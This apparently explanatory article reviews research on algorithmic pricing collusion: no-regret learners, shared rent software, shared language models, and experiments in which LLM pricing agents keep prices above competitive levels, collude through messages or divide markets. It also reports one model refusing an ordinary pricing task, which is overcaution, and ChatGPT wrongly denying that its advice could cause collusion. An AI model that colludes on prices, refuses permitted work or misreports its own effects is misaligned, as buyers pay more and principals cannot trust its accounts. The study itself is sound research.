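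The two strategies form an equilibrium if the learner also has no swap regret, meaning it could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with some other price. More generally, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the optimiser faces any no-regret learner and does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn a fixed fraction of monopoly revenue. The fraction they can prove is tiny, below 1 per cent for the optimiser, so the figure of three quarters depends on the numerical results. The model also assumes each seller can see the other's whole distribution of prices, not only the price the other drew. The general result extends to logit demand, but only if buyers are sensitive enough to price differences and always buy from one of the two sellers.

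If both sellers use algorithms without swap regret, prices become competitive. The same is true of many common no-regret algorithms that respond to the rival's average past behaviour. With 20 possible prices, the proof for this second group guarantees competitive prices only after more than 10⁷⁸ rounds. That is an upper limit, and prices may become competitive much sooner.

### Does any of this count as collusion?

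Tacit collusion depends on expectations about how rivals will respond. A program with two numbers in its table has no such expectations, and an oblivious seller's model contains no other sellers. Banchio and Mantegazza still argue that spontaneous coupling is collusion, because an observer could not distinguish its results from those of sellers who punish each other but monitor imperfectly. This is a fair point about the difficulty of detection.

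Calvano and colleagues include a reward-punishment scheme in their definition of collusion partly to exclude sellers who fail to maximise profit. This requirement works well for coupling and for mistaken demand models. The learner and the optimiser are harder to classify, since neither punishes and neither could earn more by switching algorithms. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore suggest that the definition may need to be wider.

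Hartline (2026) disagrees in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, arguing that collusion requires choices by at least two sellers, each of whom had a reasonable non-collusive alternative. The learner finds the most profitable price, as any good pricing algorithm should when demand is steady. If that made it a party to collusion, it would have no acceptable way to price. Only the optimiser behaves non-competitively, by giving up profit in each round to keep the learner's price high.

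This seems right about blame, though buyers still pay 0.74. The outcome is closer to the coercion in Brown and MacKay's model, where a fast seller steers a slow one, except that here the steered seller earns as much as the one steering it.

Hartline also accepts that enforcement would be difficult, because from the outside an optimiser looks much like a shop that varies its prices with little thought. He concludes that rules meant to ensure competitive prices would have to cover both.

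## What changes when competitors share an algorithm

Two neighbouring petrol stations that both use a2i Systems' pricing software get their prices from the same source. Sellers who share software can profit even from its mistakes. Suppose two sellers offer competing brands of running shoes, and a pricing program overestimates what buyers will pay, recommending 1.60 instead of the competitive price of 1.473. If only one seller uses the program, its profit falls by 6 per cent because buyers switch to the other brand. If both use it, their profits rise by 22 per cent, and neither has much reason to complain to the supplier.

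### What the sellers have in common

Some algorithm suppliers collect confidential data from all their clients and use it to advise each of them. Information then passes between competitors, even if no client sees another's records. The competitors' prices become correlated because they rest on the same estimates of demand and the same idea of a good price. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority calls this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, and its *AI and collusion* (2026) warns that such exchanges can sustain high prices even without an explicit agreement to coordinate.

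Other sellers run the same code separately. Each copy sees only its owner's data and public prices, so nothing confidential changes hands. But the shared code determines how every copy experiments and how it reacts to a price cut. Copies with no random element can run their price experiments in step, which hides how much one seller would gain by undercutting the others. Programs with the same code can still learn different strategies, which is why Calvano and colleagues' programs at first coordinated poorly with programs trained in other sessions.

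Two sellers who consult the same pretrained language model get advice shaped by the same training, so their prices can be similar from the first day, before either has any market data. Neither seller learns anything about the other's business by using the model. Information passes between them only if the provider trains a later version on both sellers' conversations. The provider then starts to resemble a supplier that pools its clients' data.

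### Why a supplier may not want a cartel

A developer with many competing clients could design its program to maximise their joint profit. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) examines whether the developer would have an incentive to do so. In the paper's model, an outside developer sells a program that adjusts prices to changes in demand. The developer maximises its own profit, which depends on how much more a firm earns with the program than without it. A program that keeps prices high also benefits firms that don't buy it, so they have less reason to buy it.

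A small example shows how this limits the supplier. Production costs nothing, and seller 1 sells a − p₁ + 0.4p₂, where p₁ is its own price and p₂ is its rival's. Demand is weak half the time (a = 2) and strong the other half (a = 3). A seller without the program cannot tell whether demand is weak or strong, so it always charges the same price. Suppose the rival already uses the program.

| Design of the program | Price, weak demand | Price, strong demand | Profit if the seller buys | Profit if it refuses | Highest possible fee |
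|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive price at each level of demand | 1.25 | 1.88 | 2.539 | 2.441 | 0.098 |
| Most profitable for the supplier | 1.15 | 1.98 | 2.546 | 2.441 | 0.104 |
| Maximises the sellers' joint profit | 1.67 | 2.50 | 2.708 | 2.778 | none |

No seller would pay for the joint-profit design, because a seller earns more by refusing it and undercutting the rival that uses it. The supplier's best design keeps the average price at the competitive level of 1.56 but makes prices vary more with demand. This extra variation benefits the sellers when both are clients, because both charge more when demand is strong. A seller that refuses the design gains nothing from the variation, because it charges a single fixed price and only the average of its rival's prices affects its profit.

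Harrington finds more generally that outsourcing leaves average prices at the competitive level but makes them more sensitive to demand, which raises the industry's profit and hurts consumers. In the example, buyers lose about 1.4 per cent of their gains from trade. Prices in busy periods therefore rise even though the clients have no agreement and the supplier has no plan to form a cartel.

The average price can rise if a seller that refuses the program can no longer undercut a rival that uses it. Suppose each seller commits to buy the program only if the other does. If either refuses, both compete without it and earn 2.441, so the joint-profit design is worth up to 0.267 to each. These commitments are effectively an agreement between the sellers. A supplier might also favour high prices if it took a share of its clients' profits and switching to another program was expensive. The model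 assumes that firms know what they would earn without the program, but a firm that handed over its pricing ten years ago may not know this.

### How rent software worked

The best-known supplier of this kind is RealPage, a Texas company whose programs YieldStar and AI Revenue Management recommend rents to landlords. According to the US Department of Justice's August 2024 complaint, landlords gave RealPage non-public data, including the rents in signed leases and how many flats were occupied. The software used this data to forecast supply and demand, and landlords could accept or reject the rents it recommended. The case ended in a settlement that targeted the use of such non-public data.

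Signed leases contain information that a program cannot collect from advertisements. A landlord who advertises a flat at 2,000 dollars a month but offers the first month free charges an average of about 1,833 dollars a month over a year. Rivals who see only the advertisement have to guess at the discount, as the shoe sellers had to guess at each other's. A supplier with everyone's leases can see the discount and account for it in its recommendations, even if no other landlord learns of it.

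Good forecasting and coordination can both raise rents. A program that detects strong demand will recommend a higher rent even if none of the landlord's competitors use it, and it may correctly recommend leaving a flat empty for a few weeks to find a tenant who will pay more. Comparing rents before and after adoption therefore can't show that landlords coordinated.

Calder-Wang and Kim tried to separate the two explanations in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024). They collected by hand the dates when US property managers adopted pricing software and matched them to data on apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in busts than other buildings in the same market. The cuts are hard to explain by coordination alone. They are consistent with a better response to demand, but also with Harrington's model, which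 predicts larger swings. But where more buildings used the software, rents were higher for both users and non-users. Non-users had no new forecasts, so better forecasting does not directly explain why they charged more. Ordinary competition could explain it, because a landlord can charge more once its rivals do.

Calder-Wang and Kim tested for coordination directly by estimating renters' demand and comparing two hypotheses. The first is that each landlord maximises its own profit, and the second is that landlords using the same software maximise their joint profit. The two hypotheses imply different markups, and so different costs for the same observed rent.

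If both shoe sellers charge 1.925, they could be acting as a monopoly with a unit cost of 1 or competing with a unit cost of 1.53. Suppose one of them stops using the shared program and both prices fall to 1.473. If they had been competing all along, their costs must have fallen by a third on the same day for no reason. A hypothesis is suspect if it implies that costs change with something that should affect only the markup.

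The test favoured joint profit maximisation over independent pricing. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised the average markup by about 25 dollars per flat per month. This is the most direct estimate of what sharing a supplier costs buyers, but it depends on the demand model and on comparing the right hypotheses. Rents can also fit joint profit maximisation even if no landlord intended it.

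### One language model behind two sellers

In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) show how a shared language model could learn to recommend high prices. In each round, two sellers ask the model whether to charge a high or a low price and follow its advice. Profits follow Banchio and Mantegazza's common-pool game, with the growth factor now called r. If r is 1.8, each seller earns 3.6 when both prices are high and 2 when both are low. If only one seller charges the low price, it earns 3.8 and the other earns 1.8. A seller therefore earns 0.2 more by charging the low price, whatever the other does.

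In each round, the model has a hidden mode that favours either high or low prices and is the same for both sellers. Its propensity θ is the probability of the high-price mode. Language models generate text partly at random, so the two sellers may get different answers. The model's output fidelity ρ is the probability that each piece of advice matches the mode.

From time to time, the provider retrains the model on both sellers' results. Retraining compares the average profit after high-price advice with the average profit after low-price advice and moves θ towards whichever earned more. If θ starts at 0.5, the comparison depends on ρ:

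| Output fidelity ρ | Rounds in which both sellers get the same advice | Average profit after high-price advice | Average profit after low-price advice | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 52% | 2.74 | 2.86 | More low-price advice |
| 0.9 | 82% | 3.28 | 2.32 | More high-price advice |

With a fidelity of 0.9, a seller that receives high-price advice usually has a rival that received it too, so high prices look profitable. Retraining attributes that profit to the advice, when it came from the rival's price. Wu and Zeevi's oblivious sellers make much the same mistake when their prices happen to move together. With these profits, high prices look better whenever the correlation between the two sellers' prices exceeds (2 − r)/r, which is only 0.11 if r is 1.8.

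High prices can last if fidelity is above a threshold:

ρ = ½ · [1 + √((2 − r)/r)]

If r is 1.8, the threshold is two thirds, the same as Banchio and Mantegazza found for separate Q-learning programs. A program that picks its price at random in two thirds of rounds charges its preferred price in exactly two thirds of all rounds, because half of its random picks also land on that price. A shared model thus creates the same illusion as spontaneous coupling, but does so from the start.

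Above the threshold, the outcome depends on the starting value of θ, the model's tendency to recommend high prices. With a fidelity of 0.9, the sellers end up competing only if θ starts below about 0.02. From any higher starting point, θ settles at about 0.98. Both sellers then charge the high price in about 80 per cent of rounds and earn 3.42 on average. With a fidelity of 0.7, θ must start above 0.21 for high prices to take hold, and it then settles at 0.79. The model never settles on recommending high prices every time unless its fidelity is perfect, because a seller that gets rare low-price advice undercuts its rival and earns 3.8. Cao and Hu note that these occasional low prices would also make the pattern harder to detect.

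Two ordinary practices make high prices more likely in the model. Firms often reduce the randomness of a language model's answers to make its advice reproducible, which raises ρ. Providers also retrain rarely because it is expensive, so each update averages over more data. This removes the chance fluctuations that might otherwise push θ down to the competitive outcome.

The shared mode is the most doubtful assumption. If the model drew a new mode for each seller's question, the two sellers' prices would be uncorrelated and low prices would always look better. Low randomness does not guarantee a shared mode, because the sellers would send different instructions and sales data. Something common to both, such as news or recent prices, would have to push the model's answers in the same direction.

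The feedback loop is also speculative. Cao and Hu point to data-sharing policies at Google, Anthropic and xAI, but two of these cover consumer services and the third is an opt-in programme for developers. A provider would also have to learn how profitable each recommendation was, which Cao and Hu suggest it could infer from whether sellers keep following its advice. Even then, a provider that compared high and low prices against the same rival price would find that the low price always earns more.

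Their revised version, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026), concludes that anything that loosens the link between the model's tendency and the sellers' prices, including a wider choice of AI providers, favours competition. However, providers may be less independent than they look. The first version notes that smaller models often learn by imitating leading ones and that most models train on similar texts. Two experimental studies with language-model agents help show how much differences between models matter.

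### When the sellers are not alike

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests language-model agents in the shoe sellers' market. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and did not know the demand formula. Each pairing played ten games of up to 1,000 rounds. Two identical agents instructed to value future profit settled at an average price of 1.80, which is 22 per cent above the competitive price. Fish and colleagues attribute such behaviour partly to the models' tendency to avoid price wars.

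Some differences between the agents brought the price down. The average fell to 1.62 when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 1.58 when one could not see its rival's past prices. An agent paired with a trained Q-learning program never reached a stable high price. In the last round, the lower of their two prices averaged 1.51 if the program had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning.

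A difference in model size hardly affected the final price. The 32-billion-parameter agent and a 14-billion-parameter one settled at 1.78, although they took 458 rounds instead of 195. In the game that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model held its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and gradually moved toward that price. The larger model then charged slightly less than its rival, about 1.75 against 1.80. Under the logit formula, those prices give the larger model a profit of 0.343 a round and the smaller one 0.300.

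Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion between language models is fragile, but none of these pairings included models from different companies. The two model sizes came from the same family, and agents with unequal data or patience still shared a model. The Q-learning result is also weak evidence about the effect of sharing an algorithm, because 1,000 rounds gives a Q-learning program very little time to adapt.

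The drop in price also depended on the model. In a smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two identical patient agents charged 2.31, above the monopoly price of 1.925. The average fell only to 2.00 when the agents had unequal patience and to 2.09 when they had unequal data, both still above the monopoly price.

Adding sellers slowed coordination, but prices were less competitive than the reported figures suggest. Three identical patient agents charged an average of 2.00, the monopoly price for three sellers. Four charged an average of 1.63, which Keppo and colleagues report as 11 per cent above the competitive price. However, they used the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price for four is 1.33, so the agents charged about 23 per cent more than that.

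### Four sellers and four models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested models from different companies in a market with four sellers. Demand and costs are the same as in the shoe market, but the competitive price is now 1.33, which earns each seller a profit of 0.082, and the monopoly price is 2.05, which earns each seller 0.201. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. All are cheap models, and their reasoning was switched off or set to the minimum. Every agent received the same instructions and saw the last 20 rounds of prices, but the agents could not communicate.

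Lee ran 20 games of 200 rounds for each of eleven combinations and measured the last 50 rounds. In the table, the expected index for a mixed market is the average of the indices its models reached when each competed only with copies of itself.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit per seller | Collusion index | Expected index | Games with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.168 | 0.72 | – | 19 of 20 |
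| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.177 | 0.79 | – | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.110 | 0.24 | – | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | 0.064 | −0.15 | – | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.191 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.169 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.121 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.123 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 of 20 |
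| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | 0.077 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 of 20 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | 0.069 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.084 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT-only market shows why a low collusion index can mislead. Its sellers earned less than under competition because they usually charged so much that many buyers bought nothing. Buyers were worse off than under monopoly.

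Lee's data are also direct evidence that copies of a model can share a tendency. Every Gemini agent opened every game at exactly 3.00 and every Claude agent at exactly 2.50, although the models' answers were partly random. The opening prices of the GPT and DeepSeek agents varied widely. A shared tendency does not always help the sellers. In four of the twenty Gemini-only games, all four agents stayed at 3.00, where each earned 0.034 a round, less than half the competitive profit. The agents nevertheless described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

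Sharing one model is not enough for successful collusion, since four DeepSeek agents often ended close to competition. Whether sharing is necessary is less clear. The highest index came from a mixture of Gemini and Claude, and mixed markets as a whole were not significantly less collusive than single-model ones. But in every market with two models, each seller had a rival using the same model. In the only market without sharing, each seller used a different model. That market was also the only one significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, and half of its games ended near the competitive profit.

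That drop may have more to do with GPT than with the variety of models. GPT agents kept adjusting their prices towards their rivals' prices, and only 11 of the 100 games with GPT agents became stable, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. Testing a market with three different models, none of them GPT, would help separate the two explanations, but Lee did not do this.

An experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which Lee summarises, provides a cleaner comparison. Two sellers chose quantities rather than prices, using models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. Two models from different companies colluded about as much as two copies of the same model. Together with the Gemini and Claude result, this makes it unlikely that sellers need the same model to reach high prices, though similar training may still have helped them.

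In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini kept prices high but did not profit most. It opened highest and usually settled highest, so its partners could earn more by charging slightly less. When two Gemini agents met two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and captured 59 per cent of the profit gap between competition and monopoly, while the DeepSeek agents charged 1.79 and captured 87 per cent. Claude also earned slightly more than Gemini when they met, and DeepSeek earned more than Claude. GPT earned less than every partner.

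The advantage lasted because the more expensive sellers rarely retaliated. After round 30, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by cutting their own price only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents 18 per cent. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price high and its followers take more of the sales. The larger model in Keppo and colleagues' study also led, but it ended up charging slightly less than its follower and so earned more.

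The pattern across Lee's combinations is more convincing than any single result. In the main test, no difference between actual and expected indices remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, although the difference for the market with one seller of each kind was narrowly significant in a second test. The combination of Gemini and GPT fell below its expected index in the first batch of ten games and rose above it in the second. Lee expects the ranking of the models to change as companies replace them, so an update to a firm's pricing assistant could change how the firm competes.

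## How language-model agents set prices

Language-model agents can start pricing without the years of practice that Q-learning needs. The experiments by Fish and colleagues last 300 rounds, which would take 25 hours at one price change every five minutes.

### What the agent receives and returns

The model starts every round with no memory of the previous one, so the software has to send it everything it needs as text. In the design of Fish and colleagues, that text opens with a general instruction. It then gives the unit cost and a price above which no customer would buy, followed by all sellers' prices and the model's own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds. It ends with two sets of notes that the model wrote in the previous round, one with plans for prices to try and the other with insights about what has worked. The model replies with its observations, new versions of both sets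 of notes, and a price.

The notes serve part of the purpose of the table in Q-learning. When Fish and colleagues erased both sets of notes after every round, GPT-4 found the best price for a single seller in 6 of 12 runs, compared with all 12 when it kept the notes. Unlike a cell in the table, a note can contain a theory about the competitor.

Fish and colleagues first tested five models as the only seller in a market, because a model that cannot find the most profitable price alone might charge a high price against a rival through incompetence. GPT-4 passed in all three of its runs, earning at least 99 per cent of the possible profit in nearly every round after the first hundred. Claude Instant settled on a wrong price in every run. GPT-3.5 settled on a price in one run out of three, and Llama 2 never completed a run in the required format. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three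 runs, once because its advice could "potentially manipulate prices". The test makes incompetence a less likely explanation for GPT-4's later prices, though finding the best price alone is easier than finding the best reply to a rival.

### Two ways to ask for profit

In their main experiment, run in December 2023 and January 2024, Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the shoe sellers' market. The agents could not message each other, and their instructions did not mention that the competitor was also software. The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In both, they told the agent to put long-run profit first and encouraged it to explore. In the profit wording, they added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the undercutting wording, they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower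 than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting wording, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925. The profit wording led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above 1.925, and the sellers' joint profit came close to the monopoly level.

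Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents of both kinds whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, and they answered yes 20 times out of 20. The undercutting wording therefore gave the agents no new information about demand, but it seems to have changed which considerations the model acted on.

The effects of prompt wording can be hard to predict. Fish and colleagues added to the undercutting wording that earlier profit is always better than later profit. A seller who follows this should be more willing to undercut, but the average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans. By contrast, the DeepSeek-R1 agents that Keppo and colleagues tested charged roughly competitive prices when told to care only about immediate profit. Keppo and colleagues used a different model and a stronger instruction, so either could explain the difference.

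Wording also affected profits when GPT-4 agents bid against each other in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Bidders reminded that lower bids mean lower payments each made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 per cent for those reminded that higher bids win more often.

### Notes about price wars

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mention a price war. Nearly all of those are about avoiding one, and about 60 per cent come from agents with the profit wording. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a warning against price wars, erased its insights, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039. Plans that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

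Fish and colleagues erased the insights in both tests, so the erasure cannot explain both results. The notes therefore influence the price. But each shift is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so concern about price wars is probably only one of several causes.

The agents retaliated less than they wrote about retaliating. Fish and colleagues estimate that when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other's next price fell by about 0.01 with the profit wording and by 0.002 with the undercutting wording. If both sellers were charging 1.925 and one permanently cut its price to 1.662, a rival responding as estimated for the profit wording would gradually lower its price to only about 1.87. The first seller would then earn roughly 0.39 a round, well above the monopoly profit of 0.3375.

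A large and sudden cut might provoke a stronger response than these averages suggest. Still, the result fits another experiment, in which one seller used the profit wording and the other used the undercutting wording. The agent with the undercutting wording charged less and earned more. A mistaken expectation of retaliation can therefore keep prices high until a seller tests it by cutting its price.

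### Newer models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues retested the profit wording with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, retested both wordings with DeepSeek-V3.1. The collusion indices in the table are calculated from the average profits that Fish and colleagues report.

| Model | Wording | Average price | Collusion index |
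|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Profit | Well above 1.69 | Close to 1 |
| GPT-4 | Undercutting | 1.69 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | Profit | 1.79 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Profit | Above 1.473 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Undercutting | Below 1.473 | – |

Sellers did worse with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4 given the same wording. Two sellers who both charged 1.79 in every round would have an index of about 0.89, so for the index to be 0.43, prices must have varied a lot between runs, rounds or sellers. Buyers paid well above the competitive price, and the sellers missed out on much of the monopoly profit.

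DeepSeek-V3.1 agents with the profit wording ended above the competitive price in 76 per cent of Garra's runs, but above the monopoly price in about 5 per cent. With the undercutting wording, they ended above the competitive price in 29 per cent. The wording therefore also affected prices with another company's model, but the claim that both wordings produce supracompetitive prices did not hold for that model.

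Language-model agents can collude tacitly without high opening prices or a very capable model. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tests whether high prices are simply left over from high opening offers by showing each agent an initial round with prices within 0.05 of the competitive level. Even a small DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters colluded tacitly in this market.

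### What the agent can see

Two firms can use the same model and still get very different prices, depending on how they connect it to the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs, mainly using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In the first, which closely follows Fish and colleagues, the agent sees the full price history, including the rival's prices, and sets a new price every round. In the second, which is cheaper to run, the agent sees only a summary of how each of its own prices has performed. Every 25 or 50 rounds it assigns a probability to each of 21 possible prices, and the software uses those probabilities to draw prices until the next update.

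The researchers first used a market with identical goods, in which the cheapest seller wins every buyer. Costs are 0.10 and buyers pay up to 0.36, so competition should push the price almost down to cost. But two agents with the full history kept prices so high that buyers received only 15 per cent of the gains from trade. When both agents used the cheaper design, buyers received 95 per cent. The highest allowed price in this market is also the monopoly price, which may make it easier for agents to settle on that price than in the shoe market.

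To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed the first design step by step in the shoe sellers' market, running each version five times. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agent chose from a list of prices or assigned probabilities to them. Hiding the rival's price lowered prices about halfway to the competitive level, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. The complete cheaper design, with updates every 50 rounds, reduced the average price to about 1.53. Individual runs varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But Keppo and colleagues also found lower prices when one of two agents could not see its rival's past prices.

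Agents can keep prices high even when one cannot see the other's prices. In one run with identical goods, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw everything with one that saw only a summary of its own results. The second agent learned from its sales that high prices still worked, because its rival kept returning to them. It charged slightly less than the rival much of the time and earned 71 per cent of the profit over the last 100 rounds. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern anchor-and-harvest, in which one seller keeps its price high and another takes customers by charging slightly less.

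GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, also kept prices high in this market. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, two agents charged the maximum of 0.36 in almost every round and split the profit equally. With a medium amount of reasoning, the market price was still 0.34, but one seller took 96 per cent of the profit. Each setting was run only once, so these results cannot show how reasoning usually affects prices.

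A firm might adopt such an agent without expecting any collusion. In the market with identical goods, the cheaper design earned 71 to 72 per cent of the joint profit over 2,000 rounds against four conventional learning algorithms, mainly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. Agents that keep prices low against older software could therefore spread through a market, and prices would then depend on how the agents deal with each other. But a conventional algorithm that calculated what every possible price would have earned took 71 per cent of the joint profit against an agent with the full price history.

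### When agents can send messages

If two sellers' agents can exchange messages, they can collude explicitly, with one proposing a high price and the other accepting it, even if neither owner asked them to.

Fish and colleagues point to a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which agents run vending-machine businesses. The agents, which included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, could communicate other than through prices and did so to collude. This shows that language-model agents may use a communication channel to fix prices when they have one, but it is not evidence of tacit collusion.

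Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published in August, comes closer to separating the two. Its experiments on groups of Claude agents found collusion, among other problems. According to thespacelab.tv's *Anthropic Claude AI Agents Started a Turf War and Sabotaged Each Other* (2026), agents in pricing games coordinated around price floors even after Anthropic removed direct communication. 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese summary of the research, attributes this to public signals between agents built on the same model. Thespacelab.tv does not report whether these floors were above the competitive price.

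Agents can also avoid competing by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model agents with lasting memory chose how much of each of several goods to sell. They came to specialise in different goods without exchanging messages. An investigator who looked only for matching prices could miss this, because the sellers no longer offer the same goods.

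Messages between agents become dangerous when they go to a competitor, but they are harmless in many other settings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, for example, agents traded real belongings on behalf of people. One agent asked whether the seller of a spray-painted picture would accept less than 10 dollars, which is ordinary haggling between a buyer and a seller.

### Selling to a shopping agent

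Buyers are starting to use language-model agents too, which have weaknesses sellers can exploit. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of a list 77 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly. The paper also cites a study which found that shopping agents strongly favour the first proposal they receive, making response speed 10 to 30 times as valuable as quality. A fast seller could therefore win sales from such agents without offering a better deal.

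Affonso simulates a platform, six sellers and one shopping agent. The agent gives each product a score:

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

The probability that the agent chooses a product is proportional to e^score. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, and the worst has a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32. Based on quality and price alone, the agent is about 6 per cent more likely to choose the best product than the worst. First place in the list adds 1.30 to a product's score, which multiplies e^score by 3.7. Badges such as "Top Pick" and carefully worded descriptions also raise the score.

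The platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on payments from sellers. Sellers decide how much to pay and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to the shopping agent. Both sides use Q-learning, and neither communicates with the other. The buyer's gain is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who adapts | Buyer's average gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
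| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Only the sellers | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Only the platform | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The sellers' tactics help buyers slightly as long as the platform ranks by quality, because better products have higher margins and their sellers can spend more on descriptions. When the platform learns to sell the top positions, sellers of worse products can buy them, and the lowest-quality seller's share of sales rises from 5.5 to 18.6 per cent. The sellers' tactics and the platform's sale of positions together do more than twice as much harm as the sum of their separate effects.

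Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion because the platform and the sellers are at different levels of the market. The outcome is exploitative, but it isn't tacit collusion in the usual sense, because neither side holds back for fear of the other's reaction. Each gains from exploiting the agent whatever the other does. A fixed formula sets prices in the simulation, so they cannot rise, and buyers lose by getting worse products instead.

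The size of the loss also depends on a starting point that is unusually good for buyers. With every bias term at zero, Affonso's formula gives buyers an average gain of only about 0.14, less than they get when both sides exploit the biases. The agent gives so little weight to quality and price that without its biases it would choose almost at random. Buyers do well in the first row of the table because the platform lists the best product first and the agent favours whatever is listed first. The simulation is therefore better evidence of the power of whoever controls the ranking than of the harm biases do by themselves. It also uses a formula in place of a real language model, so a shopping agent that gave quality more weight could behave quite differently.

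### From simulated shops to real ones

Real sellers face conditions that these experiments leave out. Bichler and colleagues list stock levels, customers who search, large product ranges, and competitors who change prices at different times. Fish and colleagues note that they studied only one fixed length of play. Any of these could disrupt a shared high price, although GPT-4's prices stayed above competitive levels when demand varied slightly at random and when one seller offered a better product.

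How firms use the software may matter just as much. Asking a language model for every price is expensive, which favours designs that use summaries and update less often. Those designs produced lower prices when both sellers used them. But online sellers can usually see each other's posted prices, which helped agents keep prices high. Some suppliers also offer systems in which an agent proposes a price change and a person approves it. That person could stop an obvious mistake, but might see nothing wrong with a steady high price that earns a good profit.

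A well-meaning seller can't rule out collusion by asking the model. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether using its pricing help would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. Their experiments with GPT-4 had already produced near-monopoly profits, though the instructions never mentioned collusion.

There is much less evidence from actual firms. Fish and colleagues cite Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. But AI pricing covers many kinds of software, and better forecasts of demand could also raise markups. None of the experiments with language-model agents measured how prices changed after competing shops started using such agents.

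## Trading algorithms that profit at other traders' expense

A shop's customers lose when its prices are too high. In a financial market, a price that is too high or too low hurts either the buyer or the seller. A trading program profits by buying an asset for less than it turns out to be worth, or selling it for more, and the other party to the trade loses the same amount.

### Why informed traders gain by holding back

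Market makers are dealers who stand ready to buy and sell at any time. If one buys at $99.95 and sells at $100.05, the 10-cent difference, called the spread, pays for the service. Informed traders, such as some hedge funds, know something about an asset's value that its price does not yet reflect. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as needing cash.

When informed traders buy, market makers see the extra demand and raise the price. Each purchase therefore reveals part of what the traders know. Price informativeness is how much prices reveal about an asset's true value.

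Suppose an asset is usually worth 100 dollars, but two informed traders know that it will pay 112 this time. The price rises by one dollar for every 100 units they buy, and both pay the final price.

| Situation | Trader 1 buys | Trader 2 buys | Price | Profit, trader 1 | Profit, trader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 400 | 400 | 108.00 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Cartel | 300 | 300 | 106.00 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
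| Trader 1 breaks ranks | 450 | 300 | 107.50 | 2,025 | 1,350 |

The traders face the same dilemma as the shoe sellers, but with quantities instead of prices. Each earns more if both limit their buying, because every purchase makes the asset more expensive for both. Each could also make a one-time gain of 225 by buying more than agreed. If opportunities like this kept recurring, the threat of permanent competition would deter such overbuying as long as the discount factor was at least 0.53.

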